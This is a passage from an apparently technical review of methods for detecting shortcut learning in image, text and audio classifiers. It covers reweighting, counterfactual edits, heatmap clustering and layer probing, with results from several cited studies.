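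They turn this into a weighted estimate. The analyst chooses a control variable *V*, such as the test result, and reweights the whole population so that *V* has the same distribution as in group *a*. If *M*(*a*) is the model's performance on the reweighted population, the statistic is

*T*(*a*) = performance in group *a* − *M*(*a*)

In the example, the model is right for 90% of people with low results and 80% of those with high results. Reweighting to match group A gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88%, which is the model's actual accuracy in that group, so *T*(A) = 0. *T*(B) is also 0. Another model might use the same rule in group A but predict disease for everyone in group B. Its accuracy in group B would be 52%, but reweighting to match group B gives about 73%, so *T*(B) would be about −21 points, a gap that the difference in test results cannot explain.

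A bad model can also have a *T* of zero. A model that classified everyone as healthy would get zero here, because it would make the same errors in both groups for any given test result. The choice of *V* also matters, as in the method of Cai and colleagues. *V* should capture the legitimate differences between the groups but leave out the suspected feature, because otherwise even a network that used only that feature would get zero.

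Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to US census data. Controlling for the inputs explained differences between racial and ethnic groups better when a model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance coverage. For insurance, adding group membership to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the relation between the other inputs and coverage differed between groups. They do not know the true causal graph for these data, so the results are evidence about statistical relations, not causes.

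### Shortcut testing

Reweighting leaves the model unchanged, whereas Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, retrain it to encode a patient attribute more or less strongly and check whether the gap between groups changes too. They work mainly with age, which is a real risk factor for many diseases, so they do not count every use of it as a shortcut. They define shortcut learning as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

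Brown and colleagues' main model predicts effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from a chest X-ray. It has a feature extractor and a final layer, or "head", for the diagnosis. They added a second head that predicts age from the same features. During training, the age head's errors also adjust the feature extractor, and they multiplied these adjustments by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the extractor encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes it remove information about age. They trained 125 models, using 25 factors with five random starts each.

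For each model, they then froze the feature extractor, trained a new linear predictor of age on its output and recorded the average error in years. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4. The ordinary effusion model's error was between these, at 11.9, so it encoded some information about age without being trained to.

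They measured unfairness by *separation*, which is how much the model's error rates change with age. They fitted one logistic curve to the predictions for patients with effusion and another to those for patients without it, then averaged the absolute values of the two slopes. A separation of zero means neither error rate steadily rises or falls with age. With a separation of *s*, the odds of a positive prediction change by a factor of about *e*^(10*s*) per decade of age, or by 10.5% if *s* is 0.01.

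Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the age predictor's error and separation, leaving out models that had become too inaccurate at diagnosis. They did this for three versions of the training data. They made the biased version by preferentially dropping older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, and the balanced version by dropping patients until the ages of the two classes roughly matched.

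| Training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without effusion | Correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | about zero | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The negative correlation indicates a shortcut because Brown and colleagues measured the encoding of age by an *error*, which is larger when the model encodes age less. Lower separation means that a model is fairer, so the negative correlation means that models with less information about age were fairer. In another experiment, a model predicted an enlarged heart, and they measured its encoding of race by AUROC, which rises as encoding gets stronger. The correlation there was 0.469, and the positive sign indicated a shortcut.

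Models that encoded age about equally well differed widely in fairness. Among models with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, average separation was 0.0016 after balanced training (a disparity of 1.6% per decade of life) and 0.0384 after biased training (47% per decade). Only biased training rewarded the models for using age to make the diagnosis.

Brown and colleagues also tested a model that classifies skin conditions. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients. The model encoded age strongly and was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients, but separation did not depend significantly on how strongly it encoded age (correlation −0.177, *p* = 0.075). Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes of the gap, such as acne that looks different at different ages, less accurate labels, or poorer data for some patients.

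The reported acne disparity of up to 53% per decade is on a different scale from the 47% for biased effusion training. The 47% is an increase in the odds, whereas the 53% appears to be a decrease. Expressed as an increase, the acne figure would be about 113%. So the largest disparity in the study was in a model where the test did not detect a shortcut.

The acne result is weaker evidence against a shortcut than it may seem. Its correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that Brown and colleagues took as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. Judging from the *p*-values, each correlation is based on roughly a hundred models, too few to tell the two apart. The contrast between biased and balanced X-ray data is much clearer.

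The method tests for a shortcut in a training set-up rather than in a single trained network, and it does not measure how much of the gap the shortcut causes. It needs models that vary widely in how much information about age they encode, and enough patients to measure fairness reliably. Removing information about age may also remove signs of disease that vary with age, and in the original data the fairer models were somewhat worse at diagnosis.

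### When the correlation is not the main difficulty

The comparison can also be between ordinary training and training that discourages the shortcut. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, use it to measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model normally and another with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so that the shortcut no longer pays. Their statistic is

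*K* = log [ P(*Y* | *X*, reweighted model) / P(*Y* | *X*, ordinary model) ]

where *X* and *Y* are the inputs and correct labels of the worst group in the test set. *K* is positive if the reweighted model gives those labels a higher probability, and zero if the models do equally well.

Bell and colleagues checked *K* on altered versions of Waterbirds. It rose when they strengthened the correlation or obscured the bird, and fell when they obscured the background. A count of how often bird and background match would register only the first of these changes. Here are some of their results for standard datasets, with the standard deviation of an ordinary model's accuracy across groups:

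| Dataset | Spread of accuracy across groups | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 23.6 points | 2.39 |
| Waterbirds | 12.7 points | 1.32 |
| NICO++ | 11.1 points | −0.47 |
| MultiNLI | 10.8 points | −0.15 |

NICO++, a set of photographs of objects and animals in different settings, has nearly as large a spread in group accuracy as Waterbirds. But reweighting improved predictions in the worst Waterbirds group and worsened them in the worst NICO++ group. An analyst who saw only the group accuracies could easily attribute both gaps to a shortcut. Bell and colleagues also found a low *K* for Dollar Street, which contains household photographs from around the world, and suggest that factors other than spurious correlation may explain much of the difference between regions.

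*K* depends on the type of model. Bell and colleagues used the image network ResNet-50 for CelebA and NICO++ but the language model BERT for MultiNLI, so the values for CelebA and MultiNLI are not directly comparable. The negative value for MultiNLI still means that reweighting failed to help BERT in its worst group. A low *K* does not prove that there is no shortcut, because a reweighted network that memorises the few conflicting training examples may still use the shortcut for new ones. However, Bell and colleagues got almost identical values with another training method that focuses on the worst group.

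If gaps between groups have different causes, we shouldn't expect methods for removing shortcuts to rank the same way on every dataset. Bell and colleagues compared Yang and colleagues' published results for many methods. Across methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy on NICO++. The best method on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining, was second worst on NICO++. Even between Waterbirds and CelebA, the correlation was only mildly positive.

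One recommendation is to calculate *K* for a new dataset and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest *K*. On five of eight datasets tested, this matched or beat the worst-group accuracy from choosing a method by its average over benchmarks. The gain was about one point at most.

### Editing only the suspected feature

The most direct test is to edit the suspected feature, as Ravuru and Srivastava did with word patterns, and compare the model's predictions before and after. The two groups are then alike apart from the edit. The edited images need no diagnosis, because the test measures changes in the predictions rather than their accuracy.

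Weng and colleagues developed FastDiME, a method that makes such edits to photographs and X-rays. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. FastDiME adds noise to an X-ray and then removes it, while a separate classifier guides the result towards, for example, "no pacemaker". An automatically computed mask limits the changes to a small part of the image.

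To check that the edits detect shortcuts, they trained networks on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples had the suspected feature, with 50% being the balanced case. They then added the feature to test images without it and removed it from images with it. The table gives the average absolute change in predicted probability:

| What the network predicts | Edited feature | 100% | 75% | 50% |
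|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The changes grew with the correlation in the training data, as expected if the networks had learned the shortcut. But even in networks trained on balanced data, the predictions changed by 0.03 to 0.14. A change of 0.12 after removing a pacemaker is therefore not evidence of a shortcut by itself. One has to compare it with the change in a network trained on balanced data.

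The direction of the change helps with interpretation. In the network with the strongest pacemaker correlation, removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. In the balanced network, individual predictions still changed, but the average change was at most 0.02 for either edit. With the balanced face data, both adding and removing a smile lowered the predicted probability. A network that used smiles as evidence for one class would change its prediction in opposite directions for the two edits, so part of that change probably came from the editing itself.

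An edit can change more than the intended feature because the generator learns from data that contain the same correlations. When it removes a pacemaker, it might also make the heart look healthier. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the guiding classifier only on images of patients with the disease, but some of their edits still made unintended changes or failed to change the intended feature convincingly. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) traces some unwanted changes to a common technique that uses a single strength setting for all attributes. Its method reduces these changes by controlling groups of attributes separately, according to a causal graph.

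*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a tiny alteration can also change a network's answer without revealing what the network normally uses. An edit should therefore make a visible, meaningful change to the suspected feature. Balakrishnan and colleagues had five people rate each characteristic of every generated face and used those ratings in place of the generator's settings. In one case, the generator was set to produce a woman, but the raters saw a man. The researchers also removed faces that looked fake and adjusted statistically for other characteristics that had changed. They later noticed that earrings, which they had not asked the raters about, might still have affected the results.

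## Shortcuts that the labels do not cover

Measuring accuracy by group can expose a shortcut only if the validation data has labels for the feature behind it. Suppose most of the waterbird photos in a dataset came from an agency that prints its logo on its pictures. The logo appears on 90% of the waterbirds and 10% of the landbirds, and these rates are the same on land and water backgrounds. A network predicts "waterbird" whenever the logo is present and "landbird" otherwise. The validation set has labels for the bird and the background, but not for the logo.

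This network classifies 90% of the pictures in each of the four labelled groups correctly, so its worst-group accuracy equals its overall accuracy. A network that looked only at the bird and made mistakes on a random tenth of the pictures would have the same four group accuracies. If we split every group again by logo, the first network scores 100% where the logo matches the class and 0% where it doesn't, while the second scores 90% everywhere. On photographs from a source that prints no logos, the first network would classify every bird as a landbird.

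The example works because the logo is equally common on both backgrounds within each class. If images of waterbirds on water had the logo more often than images of waterbirds on land, a gap would appear between the labelled groups, and an analyst would probably blame the background. No single labelled feature could explain the accuracy of the networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained on UTKFace, so these networks may be a real case of an unlabelled shortcut.

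### Clustering explanation heatmaps

One way to look for unlabelled features is to ask which parts of each picture contributed to the network's answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score of the chosen class and passes it back through the network. If *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributes to the input of unit *j* in the next layer, unit *i* receives the relevance

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₘ *z*ₘⱼ] × *R*ⱼ

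where *m* runs over all the units that feed into *j*. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the original score and form a heatmap. A single heatmap can look harmless because that picture happens not to contain the shortcut. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method from 2019, therefore compares the heatmaps of a whole dataset:

1. Compute a heatmap *h*ᵢ for every example.
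2. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours with the weight exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²), and set all other weights to zero.
3. Put the weights in a matrix *S* and their row sums on the diagonal of a matrix *D*. The eigenvectors of *I* − *D*⁻¹*S* with the *k* smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap *k* coordinates. If the heatmaps formed *k* groups with no links between them, all heatmaps in one group would get the same coordinates.
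4. Cluster the coordinates, and have a person look at each cluster to work out what the network used there.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender tested how well such clusters replace true feature labels. They deliberately made the conditions hard. Every dataset except one, which was naturally small, had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with the same strong correlation between the spurious feature and the class in both sets. In the "symmetric" versions, the feature matched the class in 98% of images, which left two conflicting groups with eight training images and two validation images each. In the "asymmetric" versions, the feature was split evenly in one class and 98 to 2 in the other, so only one group was that small.

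The datasets were Squares (is a small square dark or bright, with background brightness as the shortcut), CelebA faces classified as smiling (with the opacity of an added watermark) or as blond (with gender), Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue images, with the colour cast of the hospital) and Follicles (the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size). Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 on each version. In the table, the last column gives the share of the images SpRAy assigned to each small group that really belonged there:

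| Dataset | Overall accuracy, validation | Balanced accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, test | SpRAy's small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 92.0% | 68.1% | 12.0% | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% | 20% and 58% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 77.5% | 59.4% | 1.0% | no usable labels |
| Blond, symmetric | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% | no usable labels |
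| Blond, asymmetric | 89.0% | 76.2% | 40.6% | no usable labels |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% | 73% in one class, no usable labels in the other |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 88.5% | 75.4% | 42.1% | 82% |
| Follicles | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | 76% and 63% |

SpRAy worked well only on Squares, where the spurious feature is simple and fills most of the image. On the symmetric Smiling data, only 6 of the 30 images it put in one of the small groups belonged there. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it had to split one class into two groups of equal size, and about two thirds of those labels were correct, compared with half for random guessing.

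In some cases where SpRAy failed to find the labelled shortcut, it may have found a different one. In Camelyon17, it separated images with a black bar across them, an artefact that appeared in only one class. In the Blond data, it grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. The networks may well have used both features, but nobody had labelled them, so Delzer and Bender could not measure accuracy by group for either one.

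Even the successful cases needed a lot of human input. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew most clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. The best layer for computing the heatmaps also varied. An intermediate layer worked better for Squares, and one of the last two layers worked better for most of the others. Delzer and Bender also knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same clusters.

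To see how much the label errors matter, they ran four methods for removing shortcuts twice, once with true labels and once with SpRAy's. Averaged over the four methods, balanced accuracy on the test set was:

| Dataset | Before correction | With true labels | With SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 67.9% | 69.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 82.2% | 78.1% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 62.1% | 58.8% |
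| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 79.9% | 76.7% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.6% | 74.2% |

On the two medical datasets, most of the improvement disappeared with SpRAy's labels. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels gave slightly better results than the true labels. This was probably due to chance in choosing the model, since SpRAy's labels can't be more accurate than the true ones.

### Choosing a model with two examples per group

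With two validation images in a group, measured accuracy in that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the balanced accuracy by 12.5 points. A model that is right on half of the group will classify both images correctly a quarter of the time. A search over many settings will therefore tend to find models that scored well by chance.

Delzer and Bender repeatedly found that validation accuracy did not select the best model. One of their methods removes the direction of the spurious feature from the activations of a chosen layer. On asymmetric Blond, removing it at layer 6 gave the best test accuracy, but validation accuracy was highest when it was removed at layer 1, so they had to select that model. On Follicles, the selected model reached 76.6% balanced accuracy, while another that differed only in how the direction was calculated reached 81.1%.

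Wrong labels did more harm in validation than in training. With SpRAy's labels for symmetric Smiling, one of another method's 20 best-scoring candidates did about as well on the test set as the best model trained with true labels. The noisy labels were good enough to train that candidate, but a worse one scored higher on the mislabelled validation images. On Follicles with SpRAy's labels, validation accuracy was unrelated to test accuracy among that method's top 20 candidates.

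Only one method in the comparison needs no feature labels. It edits images until the network's answer changes, then has a teacher judge whether the class really changed. It had the highest balanced accuracy in six of the nine versions. However, the teacher was a network trained on group-balanced data, so the experiment shows what the method can do with a reliable teacher. In practice, the teacher would have to be a human expert.

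### Starting from errors or representations

The simplest substitute for group labels is the list of examples a network gets wrong, which Liu and colleagues use in *Just Train Twice*. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for what misclassified examples have in common with correctly classified ones. If a network calls some landbirds waterbirds, the last-layer representations of those landbirds may share something with those of real waterbirds, such as a trace of the water in the background.

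Let *v* be an example's representation and *A* a matrix with *K* learned columns. The part of *v* that lies in the space spanned by those columns is

*s* = *A*(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v*

Zheng and colleagues fit *A* so that the network's last layer gives the same answer when it receives only *s*, for both the examples correctly assigned to a class and those wrongly assigned to it. A second term keeps *s* close to *v*. They use held-out examples, which the network can't have memorised.

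This can capture features that are hard to label, such as a few particular pixels, but the directions it finds have no names. They also need not represent shortcuts. A network could mistake a landbird shaped like a duck for a waterbird because of its shape, and the method would pick up that shape. The result also depends heavily on *K*. If *K* equals the length of *v*, then *s* is *v*, which reproduces the network's answers perfectly without isolating anything. Zheng and colleagues treat *K* as a setting to tune.

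### Several patterns within one shortcut

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that a cluster of errors shows where a model fails but not whether a shortcut is responsible. Their method compares heatmaps from three networks. The first is the network under test, which is trained on skewed data. The second is a reference network trained on the same classes with approximately balanced data. The third is trained to predict the spurious feature.

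Achara and colleagues divide each heatmap into a grid and rank the cells by relevance. Then they subtract what the reference ranking predicts from the other two rankings and correlate the remainders. A high correlation means that the tested network and the feature network emphasise the same places to a degree that the reference ranking doesn't explain. With *R* cells and standardised remainders *z*₁ and *z*₂, the correlation is Σ *z*₁ᵢ*z*₂ᵢ / (*R* − 1), so each product gives one cell's contribution. The positive products form a "shortcut map". Exchanging the roles of the reference and feature networks gives a "task map". They sort the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns.

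The researchers tested the patterns on Waterbirds, CelebA, chest X-rays, tissue images and skin lesions. They fitted the patterns on half of each test set, calculated the error rate for each pattern, and used those rates to rank the images in the other half by risk. The fifth of images ranked riskiest contained well over a fifth of the errors, so the ranking helps an auditor decide which images to look at first.

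Evidence that the maps show what the networks use is more mixed. Achara and colleagues tested this by hiding an eighth of each picture. For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, using the maps for each pattern, hiding the task regions lowered accuracy by 26.5 points, hiding random regions lowered it by 8.7, and hiding the shortcut regions raised it by 1.3. So the task regions did contain something the network needs. Hiding the shortcut regions should also have narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups, but it widened the gap by 1.7 points, perhaps because plenty of background was still visible. On chest X-rays, hiding the shortcut regions narrowed the ResNet's gap by 5.9 points, but hiding random regions narrowed it by 5.7.

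Changing activations inside the networks worked better. Weakening shortcut regions and strengthening task regions narrowed the Waterbirds gap by 5.4 points for the ResNet and 9.7 for a vision transformer. Because the method makes both changes at once, these results don't show how much of the gap came from the shortcut regions. The method also needs labels for the spurious feature to train its second and third networks, so it can reveal different patterns within a known shortcut only after someone has suspected that shortcut.

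### Describing recurring sounds in words

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) find candidate shortcuts and name them. They silence random stretches of a recording, see how the classifier's output changes, and fit a second model that estimates the importance of each tenth of a second. They keep the most important 10% of the recording and silence the rest. Six audio-language models, which describe sounds in text, then caption what is left. For each captioning model, a language model reads the captions of 30 recordings per class and lists five concepts that recur in that class and not in the others. A concept becomes a candidate if it appears in at least three of the six lists.

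For the test, they chose five sounds that often occur together with another sound. They trained one classifier on recordings where the target always came with its companion and another on recordings without the companion. The table shows how well the first kind of classifier recognised the target, as the average of its recall on the target and on everything else:

| Target and companion | Companion present | Companion absent | Companion among the concepts? |
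|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" (5 of 6) |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous Sound" (3 of 6) |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male Speech" (5 of 6) |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" (4 of 6) |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | No |

The classifiers had learned four of the shortcuts, and the method named three of them clearly. It described the fourth, wind, only as "Continuous Sound", so a user would have to listen to the recordings to identify it. One captioning model named the wind, but the others missed it, so the vote meant to filter out errors made by a single model also removed the correct answer.

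The method raised no false alarms, as it never listed the companion for the dog classifier or for the five classifiers trained without companions. With only six classifiers, this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 39%. It also counts only the companions that Bolaños and colleagues had chosen. For the clean applause classifier, the method also listed "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion". The explosion was probably applause that the captioning models misidentified, and the beeps may have been music cut short. Crowd noise was present in most of the clips and could be another shortcut. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had to check all three.

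### Writing the candidate as a program

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model propose each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, so that a computer can check every example for it. On MultiNLI, the model proposed 625 patterns from batches of sentence pairs, without seeing the labels. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. They tested each pattern for an association with each of the three labels, which made 516 tests, and corrected for that number. The correction is essential because about 26 tests would succeed at the usual 5% threshold even if no pattern were related to any label. They then repeated the successful tests on the 30% of the sample they had set aside, and kept ten patterns after further filtering and ranking.

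Then they checked whether each classifier still chose the associated label unusually often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. Both models did so for all ten patterns. The edits described earlier, which remove a pattern but keep the meaning, confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The largest effect was in sentence pairs that shared more than two words, where removing the overlap lowered the probability of "the first sentence implies the second" by 15 points. A person who read 100 of the edits from MultiNLI and CivilComments judged that 94 had kept the right label.

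In CivilComments, the patterns recovered six of the eight identity categories that human annotators had labelled, but missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words associated with the label found only insults. However, the main edits removed several of the ten CivilComments patterns at once, so the measured drops are upper limits on what each pattern contributes.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava tested the method on film reviews, where words such as "terrible" are legitimate evidence for a negative label. The method confirmed none of the 13 patterns it tested, which they take as a sign that it doesn't flag legitimate features. But the result may show only that the classifier doesn't depend on those particular words, because an edit that has to keep a review negative will often replace "terrible" with another negative word.

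This method can't find a shortcut that no line of code can express, such as the topic or style of a text. On one part of a dataset for testing reward models (which score AI answers by how much people would like them), it kept none of 95 candidates. Ravuru and Srivastava note that they can't tell whether that part has no surface patterns or only patterns their programs can't describe.

### Turning a candidate into a test

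A cluster, a caption or a line of code is only a suggestion of what the shortcut might be. Suppose a cluster of heatmaps points to the corner of the bird pictures where the agency prints its logo. The next step is to define the logo feature clearly enough that two people would label it the same way, then label it on new validation pictures, preferably without seeing the network's answers. In 100 new pictures, about ten would have a logo that conflicts with the class. A network that follows the logo would get all ten wrong, while one that makes random errors on a tenth of pictures would usually get about one of those ten wrong.

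The pictures have to be new because a search over many features will find low accuracy somewhere even if there is no shortcut. Suppose a network is right on a random 90% of pictures, and 200 meaningless features each appear in 50 pictures. The lowest accuracy among the features will average about 77%, which looks like a 13-point gap. On new pictures with the same feature, accuracy will average 90% again. The problem is worse for clusters built from errors, since a group that consists only of mistakes has an accuracy of 0% by definition.

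The same effect inflates some published examples. Achara and colleagues show the ten most typical pictures for two of their eight patterns, chosen for having the highest error rates among those pictures. The network misclassified nine of the ten in one CelebA pattern, but because of that choice, the result is weak evidence of the error rate on new pictures. Their ranking of the held-out half doesn't have this problem. Neither does the repeated test of Ravuru and Srivastava, because the language model was not given the labels and so could not choose patterns that happened to fit them.

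A gap that persists on new data may still have a cause other than the feature, so the last step is to change the feature itself. For the logo, this means adding it to some pictures and removing it from others, with a neutral patch of the same size as a control. This step also needs enough examples. The pattern with "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other failed the editing test for both models, but it had only 27 usable edits. The average drop in probability was 7.4 points, nearly as large as the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed with 421 edits. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that a test with so few edits would detect such an effect only about a third of the time, so the classifiers may still use this pattern.

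## Reading features from a network's layers

Editing a feature in the input shows whether it changes a network's answer, but not where inside the network the feature is represented. To find that out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that receives only the activations of one layer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run labelled examples through it and record one layer's activations *z* for each example.
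3. Train a simple classifier to predict the feature label from *z*. A linear probe computes a score *w*ⱼ · *z* + *b*ⱼ for each value *j* of the feature, just as a network's last layer does for each class.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on held-out examples.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance, and with the accuracy of the same kind of probe on an untrained network of the same design.

The fourth step is necessary because a linear probe with 2,048 inputs can usually fit any set of labels for 1,000 examples, including random ones. A probe for a spurious feature also needs data in which that feature and the class are uncorrelated. In the Waterbirds training pictures, bird type and background match 95% of the time, so a probe that detected only bird type would get the background right 95% of the time. On pictures with balanced backgrounds, it would score 50%.

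The untrained network serves as a baseline because random weights preserve much of the information in an image, even after several layers. A probe can therefore score far above chance on a network that has learned nothing.

### Two features that predict the class equally well

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used probes to measure how training changes what a network represents. Each image in their Navon dataset shows a large letter (the "shape") made up of small copies of another letter (the "texture"). Their other dataset, Trifeature, has 100,000 pictures that combine ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and probed the upper layers of each. In AlexNet, they probed the last convolutional layer and the next two layers. In ResNet-50, they probed the representation before and after the final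 averaging step.

In an untrained AlexNet, probes on the last convolutional layer identified both letters in the Navon pictures with more than 60% accuracy, where chance is 4.3%. In Trifeature, colour was the easiest feature to decode from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. Training a network to recognise a feature made it more decodable, unless decoding accuracy was already at the maximum. Features irrelevant to the task became less decodable than before training but stayed above chance.

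Hermann and Lampinen then made two features match perfectly, so that a network could learn either one. After training, one of the two was always much easier to decode. When colour and shape both predicted the class, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, while shape was less decodable than in the untrained network in two of the three layers. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape stayed decodable and texture fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. The order of colour, shape, then texture was the same in ResNet-50. It also matched the order of decodability in the untrained networks, so probing a network before training is a quick way to guess which of several features it will learn.

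If the network neglects the core feature, this limits how much repairing the last layer can help. Kirichenko and colleagues found good information about the bird in networks that relied heavily on the background. Their finding need not conflict with these results, because the background is the less reliable of the two features in Waterbirds. Hermann and Lampinen tested a similar case, in which one feature predicted the class perfectly and a second matched it in 10% to 90% of pictures. The perfect predictor always became more decodable. The second feature generally became less decodable or stayed the same, except at the strongest correlations, where it became slightly more decodable.

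### Shape in networks that follow texture

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, investigated whether ImageNet networks that rely on texture still represent shape, which they define as an object's two-dimensional outline.

Their first method estimates how much of a layer is devoted to each feature. They redrew photographs in five textures each and made two kinds of pair: the same photograph in two textures (same shape), and photographs of two different kinds of object in the same texture. If a neuron encodes shape, its activations *a* and *b* for the two pictures in a same-shape pair should be correlated across many pairs. With correlation ρ, and assuming that the neuron's activations follow a normal distribution, the mutual information between *a* and *b* is at least

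MI(*a*, *b*) ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

This bound is 0 when there is no correlation and 0.51 (with natural logarithms) when ρ is 0.8. Islam and colleagues add up the correlations over all neurons for each kind of pair, then use the totals to divide the layer's neurons among shape, texture and a remainder.

In the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 349 of the 2,048 neurons were assigned to shape and 692 to texture. When the same network was trained on pictures with misleading textures, 536 were assigned to shape and 477 to texture. The extra shape neurons were mainly in the last two of the network's five stages.

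These figures are better for comparing networks than as counts of neurons. The formula that divides the neurons among features (a softmax) gives every feature a positive share, even one the layer doesn't encode. It even assigned 276 shape neurons to BagNet9, a modified network that processes the picture only in patches nine pixels wide and so can't detect a whole outline.

The second method is a more elaborate probe, which Islam and colleagues call a read-out module. They froze the network and trained one or three convolutional layers on its activations, either to mark which pixels belong to an object or to name the class of object at each pixel. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the categories. Here are the results for ResNet-50 and a one-layer module:

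| Activations from | Object or background | Class at each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 44.7% | 4.6% |
| Stage 2 | 52.7% | 6.4% |
| Stage 3 | 59.6% | 10.9% |
| Stage 4 | 70.8% | 33.9% |
| Stage 5 | 70.6% | 50.9% |
| Stage 5, untrained network | 48.0% | 6.1% |

So a network that tends to follow texture still has a good deal of information about outlines in its later stages. Islam and colleagues also find a surprising amount in the early stages, but stage 1 scores lower than the last stage of an untrained network. Its score is therefore poor evidence that training put shape information in stage 1.

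A stronger module learns more of the task itself. With three layers instead of one, the score for separating objects from background rose from 70.6% to 79.8% for the trained network, but also from 48.0% to 58.0% for the untrained one. Without the untrained network for comparison, one might credit the trained network with what the module had learned.

Islam and colleagues also trained modules on only the neurons most specific to shape or to texture. Texture neurons gave better outlines than shape neurons for the ImageNet network, while shape neurons gave better outlines for the network trained on misleading textures. The researchers take this as evidence of which neurons each network relies on. But each module is a new classifier trained for a different task, so the experiment shows which neurons contain useful information about outlines, not which ones determine the network's answers.

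### Prediction depth and early peaks

Prediction depth, which Murali and colleagues used to measure how hard a feature is to learn, also comes from classifiers on the layers. At each layer, a nearest-neighbour classifier compares an example's activations with those of stored training examples and gives the class that is most common among the closest ones (the 29 closest, in their experiments). If *f*ₖ(*x*) is its answer for example *x* at layer *k*, the prediction depth of *x* is

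PD(*x*) = the smallest *k* for which *f*ₖ(*x*) = *f*ᵢ(*x*) for every later layer *i*

Suppose the answers at six layers are landbird, waterbird, landbird, waterbird, waterbird, waterbird. The prediction depth is 4, because the answer doesn't change after the fourth layer. The answer doesn't have to be right. Murali and colleagues leave the depth undefined if the vote is nearly tied at any of the last three layers, which happens often early in training.

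One way to detect shortcut learning is to plot how many examples settle at each layer and treat a peak in the first few layers as a warning. In one test, researchers added a white patch to pictures of ten Japanese characters, with a different position for each character. Examples settled at an average depth of 1.06 layers in a network trained on these pictures, compared with 5.25 in a network trained without patches. The network trained with patches classified only about 8% of the original pictures correctly, compared with about 98% for the other network.

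Murali and colleagues' most realistic case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on X-rays, so a network can learn to recognise the treatment instead of the disease. They trained a 121-layer network on X-rays from a public collection. After one pass through the data, the plot already had peaks at layers 4 and 40, which stayed about the same size for the rest of training. Heatmaps showed the early layers responding to drains and other irrelevant objects. The network's AUROC was 0.94 when the sick patients had a drain and 0.74 when they didn't, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons.

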